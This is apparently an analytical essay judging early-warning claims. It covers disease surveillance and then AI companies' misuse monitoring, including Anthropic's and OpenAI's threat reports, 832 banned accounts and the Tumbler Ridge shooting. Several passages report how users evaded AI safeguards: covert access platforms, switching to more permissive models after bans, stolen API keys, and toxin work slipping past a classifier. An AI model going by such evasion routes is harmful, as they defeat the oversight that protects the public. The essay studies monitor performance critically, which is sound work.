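In *An early warning approach to monitor COVID-19 activity with multiple digital traces* (2021), Kogan, Clemente and colleagues claimed a longer lead. They combined Google searches, Twitter posts, doctors' searches in the medical reference service UpToDate, readings from internet-connected thermometers and the output of an epidemic model. For each signal, they fitted an exponential curve to the last 14 days and raised an alarm when the probability that it was not growing fell below 5%. A combined alarm, based on an average of these probabilities, came two to three weeks before cases and deaths began to climb in American states between March and September 2020.

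The measured lead also depends on the choice of reference event. In the preprint, which covered only the first wave, Kogan and colleagues reported a median lead of 19.5 days over confirmed cases and 29 days over deaths. But the combined alarm came at the same time as a rise in doctor visits for flu-like illness, even though they had allowed ten days for those reports to arrive. Confirmed cases were a late reference in March 2020 because few people could get a test. The published version, which adds the summer, reports that the combined alarm also came before the rise in flu-like illness.

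Twitter gave the first alarm in 35 states during the first wave, but people in all those states were reading the same national news, so the alarms may be closer to one confirmation than 35. Kogan and colleagues acknowledge that tweets and searches may reflect news coverage. They have a good reply for searches for "fever", which rose within three days of the thermometer readings, and news can't explain those readings. The searches also rose about 21 days before deaths, which is roughly how long the disease takes to kill. Still, the order of the signals changed between waves, as doctors' searches were the slowest signal in the first wave but had the longest median lead over cases in the summer.

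In Kogan and colleagues' study, the combined alarm preceded about 75% of the rises in the official figures, while almost every individual signal preceded fewer than 60%. They counted an alarm as correct if a rise followed within 30 days, and nearly all alarms met this criterion. With a window that long, many alarms could be correct by chance. If rises start at random once every 60 days on average, 39% of alarms on random dates would be followed by a rise within 30 days. In a year with several waves, the chance baseline would be high, and any claimed precision needs to exceed it.

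*Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* (2023) came from some of the same researchers and used a stricter design. Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues tested their method in 97 counties as events unfolded, and defined an outbreak as two weeks in which each infected person infected more than one other on average. The method often raised an alarm one to six weeks before an outbreak. That range is a weakness, because a health officer can do much more with six weeks than with one, but defining the onset this way is better than counting from the first deaths.

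Lead times from Chinese search data vary for similar reasons. *Internet-based Surveillance Systems and Infectious Diseases Prediction*, a review, cites one study that found an average of 19.8 days between search and confirmed case, and another that found warning signs up to 20 days before lockdown. These similar figures don't corroborate each other, because a government can impose a lockdown at any point in an epidemic.

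### Data as they stood on the day

All the retrospective leads above depend on which version of the data the researchers used. Kandula and Shaman re-examined Google Flu Trends with vintage data, meaning the data as it stood at the time. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) later did the same for COVID-19 in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*

Insurance claims arrive late and change the record for weeks, as doctors' flu reports did. Case counts change too. In the Charlotte area of North Carolina, the reported figures showed a spike in autumn 2020 until a correction on 19 October lowered both the spike and the earlier figures.

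McDonald and colleagues forecast cases one to three weeks ahead in 306 hospital regions from June to December 2020. Their database kept every version of each series, so they could use only the data available on each forecast date. Their baseline model predicted cases from current cases and cases one and two weeks earlier. They then added one outside signal at a time and credited it only with improvement over this baseline. Three signals came from insurance claims, one from a Facebook survey that asked about sick people in the community, and one from Google searches for loss of smell or taste.

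All five signals helped overall, though one of the claims signals improved the case forecasts only slightly. To check that the gains didn't come merely from adding more inputs to the model, McDonald and colleagues replaced each signal with random noise drawn from its own history, and the gains disappeared. A company could run this good control on its misuse monitor with little effort.

They then repeated the whole test with the finished data. Accuracy looked up to 10% better than it had been in real time, a large error given that the best models beat the flat baseline by only about 20%. The finished data also changed the ranking. Two of the claims signals measure the same thing and did about equally well on finished data, so a health department using that data would have had no reason to prefer either. On vintage data, one was clearly better because later claims changed it less.

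### Forecasts at turning points

Forecasts are most valuable just before cases rise, but the signals McDonald and colleagues tested helped mainly when cases were flat or falling. During periods of growth, some of the claims signals made the forecasts worse, and only the Google searches improved the average forecast.

Google did not publish its signal until September 2020, and for the rest of the year it was always at least a week late. McDonald and colleagues therefore used its final values with no delay. Their reasons are fair, since Google had no need to revise the numbers and could have published them faster. But this was the only signal they did not test on vintage data, and it was also the only one that helped when warning mattered most.

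The largest set of real-time forecasts supports the same conclusion. The CDC and a university laboratory in Massachusetts launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020, which gathered forecasts from many teams in one public format (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*). *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million of the hub's case forecasts, from 24 teams. Most models beat a naive baseline overall, but when cases were growing in winter 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% prediction intervals contained the true number less than half the time.

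Most of these models learn from the recent past, so their forecasts for next week tend to resemble this week. McDonald and colleagues found that the typical forecast was too low during rises and too high during declines. As with the copying rule for flu, a good yearly average hides this error, so anyone checking whether a system gives warning should ask for its score in the weeks before a rise.

### BlueDot and the end of 2019

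In January 2020, news stories credited BlueDot, a Toronto company whose software scans news reports and airline data, with the first warning of the Wuhan outbreak. It had alerted its customers on 31 December 2019. The usual comparison was with the CDC's notice of 6 January and a WHO statement of 9 January, which gives a lead of six to nine days.

BlueDot's lead over HealthMap, ProMED and Wuhan's health commission was zero or slightly negative. HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, issued an alert about the pneumonia cases late on 30 December, American time, and ProMED, a mailing list with human editors, posted one the same night. The health commission published a notice on 31 December. WHO publicly mentioned the cluster on 4 January, which cuts BlueDot's lead over WHO to four days. The first known patients had fallen ill weeks before any of these reports, so all the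 alerts detected an outbreak that local doctors had already noticed.

The company sent a dated warning before the outcome was known, which most case stories lack. But it has not published a full list of its alerts, so outsiders can't count how many it sent that year or how many were false alarms. A service that alerted its customers to every cluster of unexplained pneumonia would also have flagged the Wuhan outbreak. HealthMap's system rated its own alert three out of five for seriousness, which suggests that the first report looked ordinary beside the others.

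### What each kind of test can show

A prospective record is the strongest design in this section, but it has two limits that matter more for misuse than for flu. The first is that rare harms take a long time to test. If a certain kind of attack happens twice a year and a monitor catches all six in three years, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 61%, because a monitor with that sensitivity would catch six in a row about one time in 20. The second is that a warning can prevent the harm it predicted. If a company bans an account and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the ban prevented an attack or the warning was a false alarm. Flu forecasters rarely have this problem because their forecasts have little effect on whether flu arrives.

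| Design | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case story | BlueDot and Wuhan | One alarm came before one reference event, if someone recorded the date at the time | Misses and false alarms, or whether the company chose the case for its ending |
| Backtest on final data | The New Haven sewage study | The data contain a signal related to the harm | Whether anyone could have seen the signal in time |
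| Backtest on vintage data | McDonald and colleagues | What the system would have shown on each past date | Whether its designers made choices because they knew the outcome, or whether a language model remembers it from training |
| Injected events | The hepatitis A outbreaks planted in Australian records | Sensitivity and delay at a known false-alarm rate, with an exact onset | Whether real events look like the planted ones, or how many alarms would be real in normal use |
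| Prospective record | FluSight and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub | Performance when nobody knows the outcome, with the failures included | Much about rare events, or what would have happened without the warning |

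## What AI developers have claimed since 2023

When AI developers began using the phrase "early warning" in 2023, they meant tests of their own models. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) presented a framework from Google DeepMind and several partners. Testers would check, during training and again before release, whether a model had abilities such as hacking or manipulating people, and whether it tended to use them to cause harm. They would assume that someone would misuse the model, so the result would not depend on who used it.

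OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes one such test. In it, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the five stages of making a biological weapon. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists' version did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders marked each answer out of ten without knowing which group had written it. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

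OpenAI hoped that the test could serve as a "tripwire", which would require a threshold for triggering a warning. The researchers tried counting the participants who scored at least eight out of ten. On almost every question, more participants reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but the differences were again not statistically significant, and OpenAI said that it did not know what size of increase would matter. With 100 participants, the study could detect only very large effects, so the absence of a warning would have been weak evidence of safety.

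O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that a government coordinator collect reports of dangerous new abilities in AI models and send the important ones to the agencies that could prepare a defence. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw often tell the manufacturer before they tell the public.

The proposal's lead time could be measured as the time between the private report and the day the ability becomes public knowledge. The proposal could also suffer from both false alarms and missed warnings. Companies afraid of liability might report everything and swamp the coordinator, while companies afraid of legal exposure might keep quiet. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained that nobody had defined a dangerous ability precisely enough to determine what belonged in a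 report.

### The case for watching users

By then some companies were also publishing reports on the people they caught misusing their models. OpenAI had been doing so for two years, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

Some people see AI companies as a new source of threat intelligence because of what the companies can observe. SecurityWeek claims that commercial threat intelligence is often stale, and that the big AI platforms see more malicious signals in a day than any security firm sees in a year. If a hacker prepares a phishing scheme with a chatbot, the provider can flag it at once and help defenders set a trap. The provider can also notice when several campaigns use the same tools.

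Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the argument more carefully. A social network usually discovers a propaganda operation once its posts are circulating, but an AI company may see the operators choosing targets and drafting the material. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally had to reconstruct secret weapons programmes from recovered hardware, whereas Anthropic saw people writing the guidance software. Anthropic also argues that scientists inadvertently reveal secrets to a chatbot, which gives governments time to respond with policy or, in extreme cases, arrests.

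Users reveal a lot in their chats with AI models. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert propaganda team that asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, which discussed how it hid its activity. But at least one of the team's AI-edited images had already appeared on X.

Each company also sees only part of a hostile actor's activity. OpenAI notes that these actors seldom keep to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Hersman (2026) therefore argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for an AI threat fusion centre, where government and industry would pool what they know. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, then let them return on 30 June. Hersman describes the government and Anthropic making up the rules as they went along.

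She expects the next crisis to come from biology, where there is no established channel for sharing such information and the intelligence about who wants these abilities is still classified. A centre could match an odd request on one platform with a secret report about the person who made it. But it would also collect every participant's false alarms, a weakness it would share with the weekly council proposed in the Oman Observer essay.

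### The dates in Anthropic's 2026 report

Anthropic published its report on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they can show that early detection sometimes happens, but not how often.

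The table lists what Anthropic discloses about ten of them.

| Case | Activity began | Detected | First noticed by | Harm before the ban | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage, mainly against Ukraine and Europe | Not given | Not given | Not given | Yes: stolen mail from at least eight organisations | Not given |
| Data thieves linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters | Not given | Not given | Anthropic | Yes: one theft took data belonging to about 200 companies | Not given |
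| An activist hacking European political organisations | Active in spring 2026 | Not given | Not given | Yes: break-ins at 14 or more organisations | Not given |
| Dating apps with AI posing as people | Active in April 2026 | Not given | Not given | Yes: at least 25,000 people deceived | Not given |
| A French agency's network of fake news sites | Mid-2025 | 11 September 2025 | Anthropic | 8,913 articles, few real readers | Not given |
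| Russian-run radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Not given | Not given | An outside research project | Yes: daily broadcasts | Not given |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Not given | Not given | OpenAI | Posts online, no real audience | Not given |
| A tool for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Not given | Not given | Not given | None known beyond a pilot | June 2026 |
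| Software for Russian attack drones | Mid-May 2026 | Not given | Anthropic | None reported | Not given |
| Research on altering the chikungunya virus | Not given | May 2026 | Anthropic's classifier | None reported | May 2026 |

No case has dates for both the alarm and the harm, so nobody can calculate a lead time. Nobody can calculate a usable lead either, because Anthropic never gives the date it warned a victim. The company may have good reasons for leaving out dates, since they could show an attacker which request exposed the operation, but without them outsiders have to trust its claim to early warning.

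The only exact detection date is hard to interpret. Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination in the French network on 11 September 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. If analysts noticed this the same day, the company took at least 11 weeks to act, because the report covers only operations it disrupted from December onwards. If they found the articles later, 11 September is only the date the articles were published, and the report omits the date of the alarm. The chart of Dutch syphilis cases could have misled a reader in the same way.

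Anthropic says that it disrupted this network early, before it could build an audience. But the network had already published in about 20 languages, and Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that such operations often fail to reach real people. A small audience is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic caught the network early. In another case, a former editor at a Russian state outlet used Claude to spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. Any ban during the period the report covers came at least two months after the vote.

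Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. The tip about the radio station came from a project that investigates the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation that created the station in 2017. OpenAI reported the Kenyan operator after finding that the same person had returned to its own platform. Cooperation like this is useful, but Anthropic's monitor did not give the first warning in either case.

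The profiling tool is better evidence that warnings can come before harm. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, while the tool was in its pilot stage, and found no sign that the customer had moved on to infiltrating private groups or breaking into phones. Forbidden Stories, a journalism network, had described these later stages in a 2023 investigation of a similar product, apparently from the same vendor. The warning came before the harm if harm begins with the first break-in, but it was late if harm includes sorting people by location and political views, which the operators had already done.

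A ban can also come before the worst harm and still prevent little of it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that can monitor the country's roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic concedes that banning the consultant does not affect the finished system, because it runs on local AI models. A team developing guided rockets in Yemen had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

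For the Russian espionage case, outsiders can at least compare public dates. The group attacked guests through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft had seen the attacks since early May and published an account of the method on 31 July (Microsoft, 2026). CyberInsider reports that Microsoft had observed AI-assisted operations by the group as early as February. The security firm ReliaQuest described part of the campaign on 23 July. Anthropic's report came out almost six weeks after Microsoft's. Anthropic may have warned governments privately long before that, but it has published nothing that would let anyone check.

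### Breaches that take hours

In the payroll case, the response to the alarm took ten days. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another breach went from first access to mass data theft within hours. The 7-1-7 target for health departments allows a day to notify an authority. Even if a monitor had raised an alarm at the moment of entry, a response that took that full day would have been too late in both breaches.

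An alarm could still help in two ways. First, the company's software could block the request without waiting for an analyst, which Anthropic says its most capable models now do for activities such as ransomware development. Blocking a request harms an honest user much less than closing their account, so by the cost-loss rule a company can justify it at a lower probability of misuse. Second, the alarm could detect preparations before the attack begins.

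Stolen access makes preparations harder to detect. Programs connect to a model with a key, a kind of password, and the company attributes their activity to the key's owner. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one for about three weeks. Any alert on those accounts would have pointed to the victim of the theft, and an analyst would first have had to work out that someone else was using the key.

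The lead time also depends on which victim's attack we measure it against. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, in much the same way each time. An alarm on the first day would have been too late for the first company but up to three days early for the last. Similarly, when thieves break into a software provider to reach its customers' data, a fast warning can give those customers time to change their passwords before anyone exploits the data. A company that claims a lead time should therefore say whether it is measured against the start of the campaign or the attack on each victim.

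### Five ambiguous cases in biology

Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of possible biological weapons work on its own platform. It describes five cases but could not tell in any of them whether the research was meant to harm anyone.

The chikungunya case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked all the related requests, Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Anthropic's service from countries where the company does not offer it.

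Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days, and the platform began using more permissive models for the biology requests that Claude would refuse. Bans can therefore stop a company from seeing the activity it was watching, though in this case Anthropic went on to learn more about the platform.

In the other cases, one researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and another used Claude to draft a grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The last two worked on venoms and toxins. All of this work could lead to vaccines, painkillers or better surveillance of natural outbreaks. Anthropic writes that the people involved are working scientists and says it is not claiming they intended harm. It adds that they might not know the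 purpose of their research, as many scientists in the Soviet weapons programme did not.

Anthropic banned the researchers anyway. It cited its rules on which countries may use Claude as the reason for banning the two toxin researchers. A company can check a user's location far more easily than their intentions. Anthropic withheld names and countries because identifying the researchers could put them at risk.

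These cases can't be used to validate a monitor. An analyst learns that an alarm about payroll fraud was right when the fraudster sends false emails, but a virologist may publish a paper, win another grant and retire without anyone learning whether the alarm was right. Anthropic has not settled on a definition of "real". The predictive value of the five alarms is 100% if it means research that could help a weapons programme, and 0% if it means a known attempt to build a weapon.

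In a broader search, Anthropic looked through 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in hostile countries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its classifier let most of the toxin work through because it is designed to detect known weapons that a novice might copy, not new compounds. A count of the classifier's flags would therefore leave out the kind of expert work that worries Anthropic most.

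Weapons research takes years, so monitoring users may give the longest lead time in biology. The bird flu work, for example, was at a very early stage. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists evade its controls to use Claude for dual-use research, but it doesn't claim that an attack was coming.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the largest data set on misuse, the 832 accounts mentioned earlier that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques arranged by stage of attack.

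Of the 832 users, 574 (69%) used the model to build tools, mostly malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. This gives the optimists some support, because most of the recorded misuse belongs to the stages where a warning could still help. Guru and colleagues do not report how many of these users went on to attack anyone, or when.

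They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the user's threat profile, the help the model gave and the actual or possible damage. An account can score highly with no known victim, and they state that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Moving through a victim's network was the clearest mark of a high score. The 54 users who did this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. This sign appears after the break-in, so it can't give advance warning of it.

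The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are doing riskier things, which fits the techniques that became more common, but they admit that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic has used these findings to retune its classifiers towards high-risk behaviour, so a further rise could come from that change, just as Google's own changes may have caused its overestimates of flu.

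The choice of accounts creates another problem. From the accounts that Anthropic banned, Guru and colleagues chose 832 for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify the activity. An account banned after two requests would leave little to classify, so the study probably left out many of the accounts that Anthropic caught earliest, and an early warning claim most needs evidence from those.

It contains no harmless accounts that the monitor flagged and no attackers that the monitor missed, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, a predictive value or a sensitivity. It also doesn't list when each user started, when the alarm came or when the ban followed. Anthropic must have many of these dates in its records. An outside assessor with access to them could calculate at least the time from first misuse to ban, even without knowing what happened to the victims.

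### The open letter of August 2026

Outsiders can also test general warnings, such as the open letter from OpenAI, Anthropic and others that appeared on 27 August 2026. The letter, included in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarised the message as a warning that there are only months to prepare.

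That autumn, authorities in three countries reported a rise. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, more than seven times the daily rate in spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

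The signatories were right about the direction, and they recorded the warning before the British and Japanese agencies reported anything. But the letter gives no end date for "the coming months", does not specify whether "far more widespread" refers to the number of attacks, victims or countries, and sets no threshold for the increase. The signatories could still have claimed to be right if attacks had grown by a tenth, or had surged only the following spring. They also gave no probability, so a forecaster could not score the letter as the CDC scores flu forecasts.

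The letter's lead time is uncertain. It was five days if measured to 1 September, the earliest start that fits the British statement. It was five weeks if measured to the start of October, when the FBI's campaigns were under way, and almost three months if measured to the British announcement. The letter urged organisations to replace old systems and governments to fund defences for hospitals and water utilities, but few of them could have done much of that in five weeks.

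The attacks had become more widespread, but the forecast's description of them as "sophisticated" is harder to defend. The British agency said that they were not novel, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In Japan, many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's total includes all unauthorised access, and it would also rise if companies became more willing to report breaches.

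A warning of more attacks also adds little to a baseline forecast, because anyone who saw the trend could have predicted growth. A forecast of the size of the jump would have been informative. For example, the signatories could have given a 70% chance that Japan's regulator would receive more than 400 such reports in October. The actual count would have been public within weeks, and the forecast would have proved right by the middle of the month.

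## The ChatGPT account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

None of the cases in Anthropic's report has dates for both the alarm and the harm, but one attack involving another company's model does, at least to the nearest month. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and a staff member at the secondary school, and finally herself. The attack wounded 27 others, according to the B.C. government (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

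### From the flag to the lawsuits

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described the company's decision not to tell the police about the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and sent it to staff, who reviewed it for rule violations and possible referral to the police. They banned it but did not refer it because they had not found "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

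The chats are not public. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, describes them as scenarios involving gun violence. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reports that the system flagged them several times that month.

According to The Post Millennial's *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooter's ChatGPT history*, which relays a Globe and Mail report, the province says OpenAI staff met its officials the day after the attack without mentioning the account. A day later the company asked for help contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The public learned of the ban from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI then confirmed that staff had considered a referral and decided against it, as CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reported on 21 February 2026.

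What happened inside OpenAI is in dispute. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the victims' law firm, Edelson, cites the Journal's report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to call the police. Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The newer complaints allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them.

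These allegations are unproven. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision and denied that public relations played any part. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had apologised in April for not alerting the police. Both sides therefore accept that OpenAI made no referral, but they disagree about who decided this and why.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

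### Seven months' warning that nobody received

OpenAI has not published the day of the flag. The lead time before the attack was between 225 days, if the flag came on 30 June, and 254 days, if it came on 1 June. The usable lead time depends on the response, so the table compares the actual response with two hypothetical ones, the first of which is as fast as the response in the payroll case.

| Response | Time taken | Usable lead |
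|---|---|---|
| As fast as in the payroll case | 10 days | 215 to 244 days |
| OpenAI takes a month to decide, and the police take another month to act | 60 days | 165 to 194 days |
| What happened, if OpenAI first reached the RCMP on 12 February | 227 to 256 days | −2 days at best |

OpenAI's software and reviewers noticed the account early, so the lead time was long, but the usable lead was negative because the company passed nothing on. By the 7-1-7 Alliance's rule, OpenAI had detected a problem but had not notified anyone. Its only response was to ban the account, which did not address the person using it.

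We can't tell whether a call to police would have prevented the shooting. The RCMP already knew of the shooter, who had a history of mental-health contacts with police, according to Newswav's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. Evidence of violent chats might have made officers take those contacts more seriously. Or they might have visited her in July, found no crime and closed the file. A warning seven months early helps only if someone can do something whose effect lasts that long, such as removing a weapon or staying in touch with the person.

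### One case at two thresholds

The flag is better evidence than most published warnings because OpenAI acted on it at the time. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, so the flag can't have come from a search of the logs after the shooting. The company also had no motive to invent a record that damages it.

The monitor detected the shooter seven months before the attack if the automated flag counts as the alarm, but missed her if the alarm is the reviewers' finding of a credible and imminent threat, the only finding that would have led OpenAI to warn the police. Anyone who counts the automated flag as a success must also count as false alarms all the harmless accounts that the software flagged. The reviewers' threshold produces far fewer false alarms.

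We know about this account only because its owner later carried out the shooting, so the case is selected on the outcome. To judge how well such flags predict violence, we need to know how many accounts OpenAI flagged for equally alarming chats and how many of their owners attacked someone. Suppose it flagged 50 such accounts in 2025, including this one, and no other owner attacked anyone. Then 2% of the flags preceded an attack. If it flagged 5,000, the figure was 0.02%. This account's chats, flag and ban would be the same in both cases. Under the cost-loss rule, either figure might justify calling the police when eight lives are at stake, but in the second case the police would receive 5,000 calls, only one of them about a future attacker.

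OpenAI could approximate this number. O'Leary wrote that under the company's newer rules it would refer the same account to the police if it found it today, but OpenAI made that judgment knowing that the account's owner had killed eight people. A stronger test would be to have reviewers apply the newer rules to every account banned for violence in 2025, without telling them which one belonged to the shooter, and count the referrals.

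Such a review might have found this account in time to act on it, if the newer criteria were in force before the attack. O'Leary dates the work on those criteria to "several months" before her letter, which suggests that it began before then. She does not say that anyone did such a review.

We also can't learn from this case how many attackers the monitor never flagged. Florida's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University whose accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Bond mentions no earlier flag in that case. If there was none, the monitor missed him at both thresholds.

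### When OpenAI tells the police

NDTV reported that OpenAI's threshold at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Many users were angry when the company disclosed in 2025 that it might report some chats to the police, according to Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, just before most of the family lawsuits, contains the current rule. The rule still uses the words "imminent and credible", but the criteria are now flexible because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. Trained staff review each automated flag, a limited subset of cases are investigated further, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with the hard ones.

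A requirement that threats be imminent is hard to reconcile with early warning. An attack seven months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense, so the reviewers in June 2025 may have applied their rule correctly. CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* reports that one of the families' lawsuits accuses OpenAI of knowing about "long-range planning", which is nearly the opposite of an imminent threat. A company that reports only imminent threats will discard the alarms with the longest lead times. If it drops the requirement, it will report many more people who are only angry or unwell, or are writing fiction.

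The lawsuits give OpenAI a strong reason to refer more people to the police, whether or not the extra referrals are useful. The families of people killed after a missed referral can sue and go to the press, whereas a harmless person visited by the police will rarely do either.

### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests, or how many users they were drawn from. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that there is no figure for any earlier quarter. Without one, nobody can tell whether the looser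 criteria raised the number of referrals.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency data requests from governments, but it gives no figure for violence referrals. The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but has not said which figures it will contain.

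To support its claim about disrupted plots, OpenAI linked to two news stories. One concerns a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he meant to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and then went home with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies the charge and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

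The record of a Florida case includes more dates. According to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, a financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him, and the FBI passed the chats to the county sheriff about six days before his arrest on 29 May 2026. Detectives used the time to compare the chats with texts he had sent her. If OpenAI had reported the Tumbler Ridge account when it was flagged, the RCMP would have had more than 30 times as long before the shooting.

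박 (2026) reported from Korea, in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, that the analyst pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer says he owned no guns. 박 dates the chats to March. If that is right, the deadline the analyst had set himself passed about two months before his arrest without an attack. He had still harassed and frightened a woman, so the referral was probably justified, but the case is weak evidence that OpenAI foresaw a killing. Arrests and convictions can show that a threat was a crime, but not what the person would have done next.

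Other companies disclose even less. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting users to the police, though it reported two within six weeks, including one who had allegedly threatened its chief executive.

### The burden on police and users

Two hundred referrals a quarter would not overwhelm the police. If each took two detectives six days, they would require 2,400 working days, or about 40 full-time detectives worldwide. Five thousand referrals a quarter would require about 1,000 detectives, most of whom would be investigating people who were never going to hurt anyone.

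Emergency dispatchers worry more about the quality of the alerts. Police1's *When AI sees a crisis but cannot call 911* considers a chatbot that calls for help by itself. The call would have to reach the right local centre from a global service, and the dispatcher might be able to identify the caller only by a throwaway email address. Software could mistake dark jokes or song lyrics for a suicide note, and pranksters could use it to send armed officers to someone's home. Human review deals with some of these problems. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, which should make the warnings faster but not more accurate.

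People concerned with civil liberties disagree about the remedy. *Between 988 and 911*, a policy proposal, would have staff refer only credible, specific and imminent threats, and would not require companies to monitor everyone. Going by OpenAI's account of what its reviewers saw, that standard would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge chats either. Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts* reports that OpenAI's staff were split between those who wanted more referrals and those who feared for users' privacy. Tim Marple, who worked on the company's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who profit from them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that Canada has no regulator with the power to examine such decisions.

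### Threats and attacks

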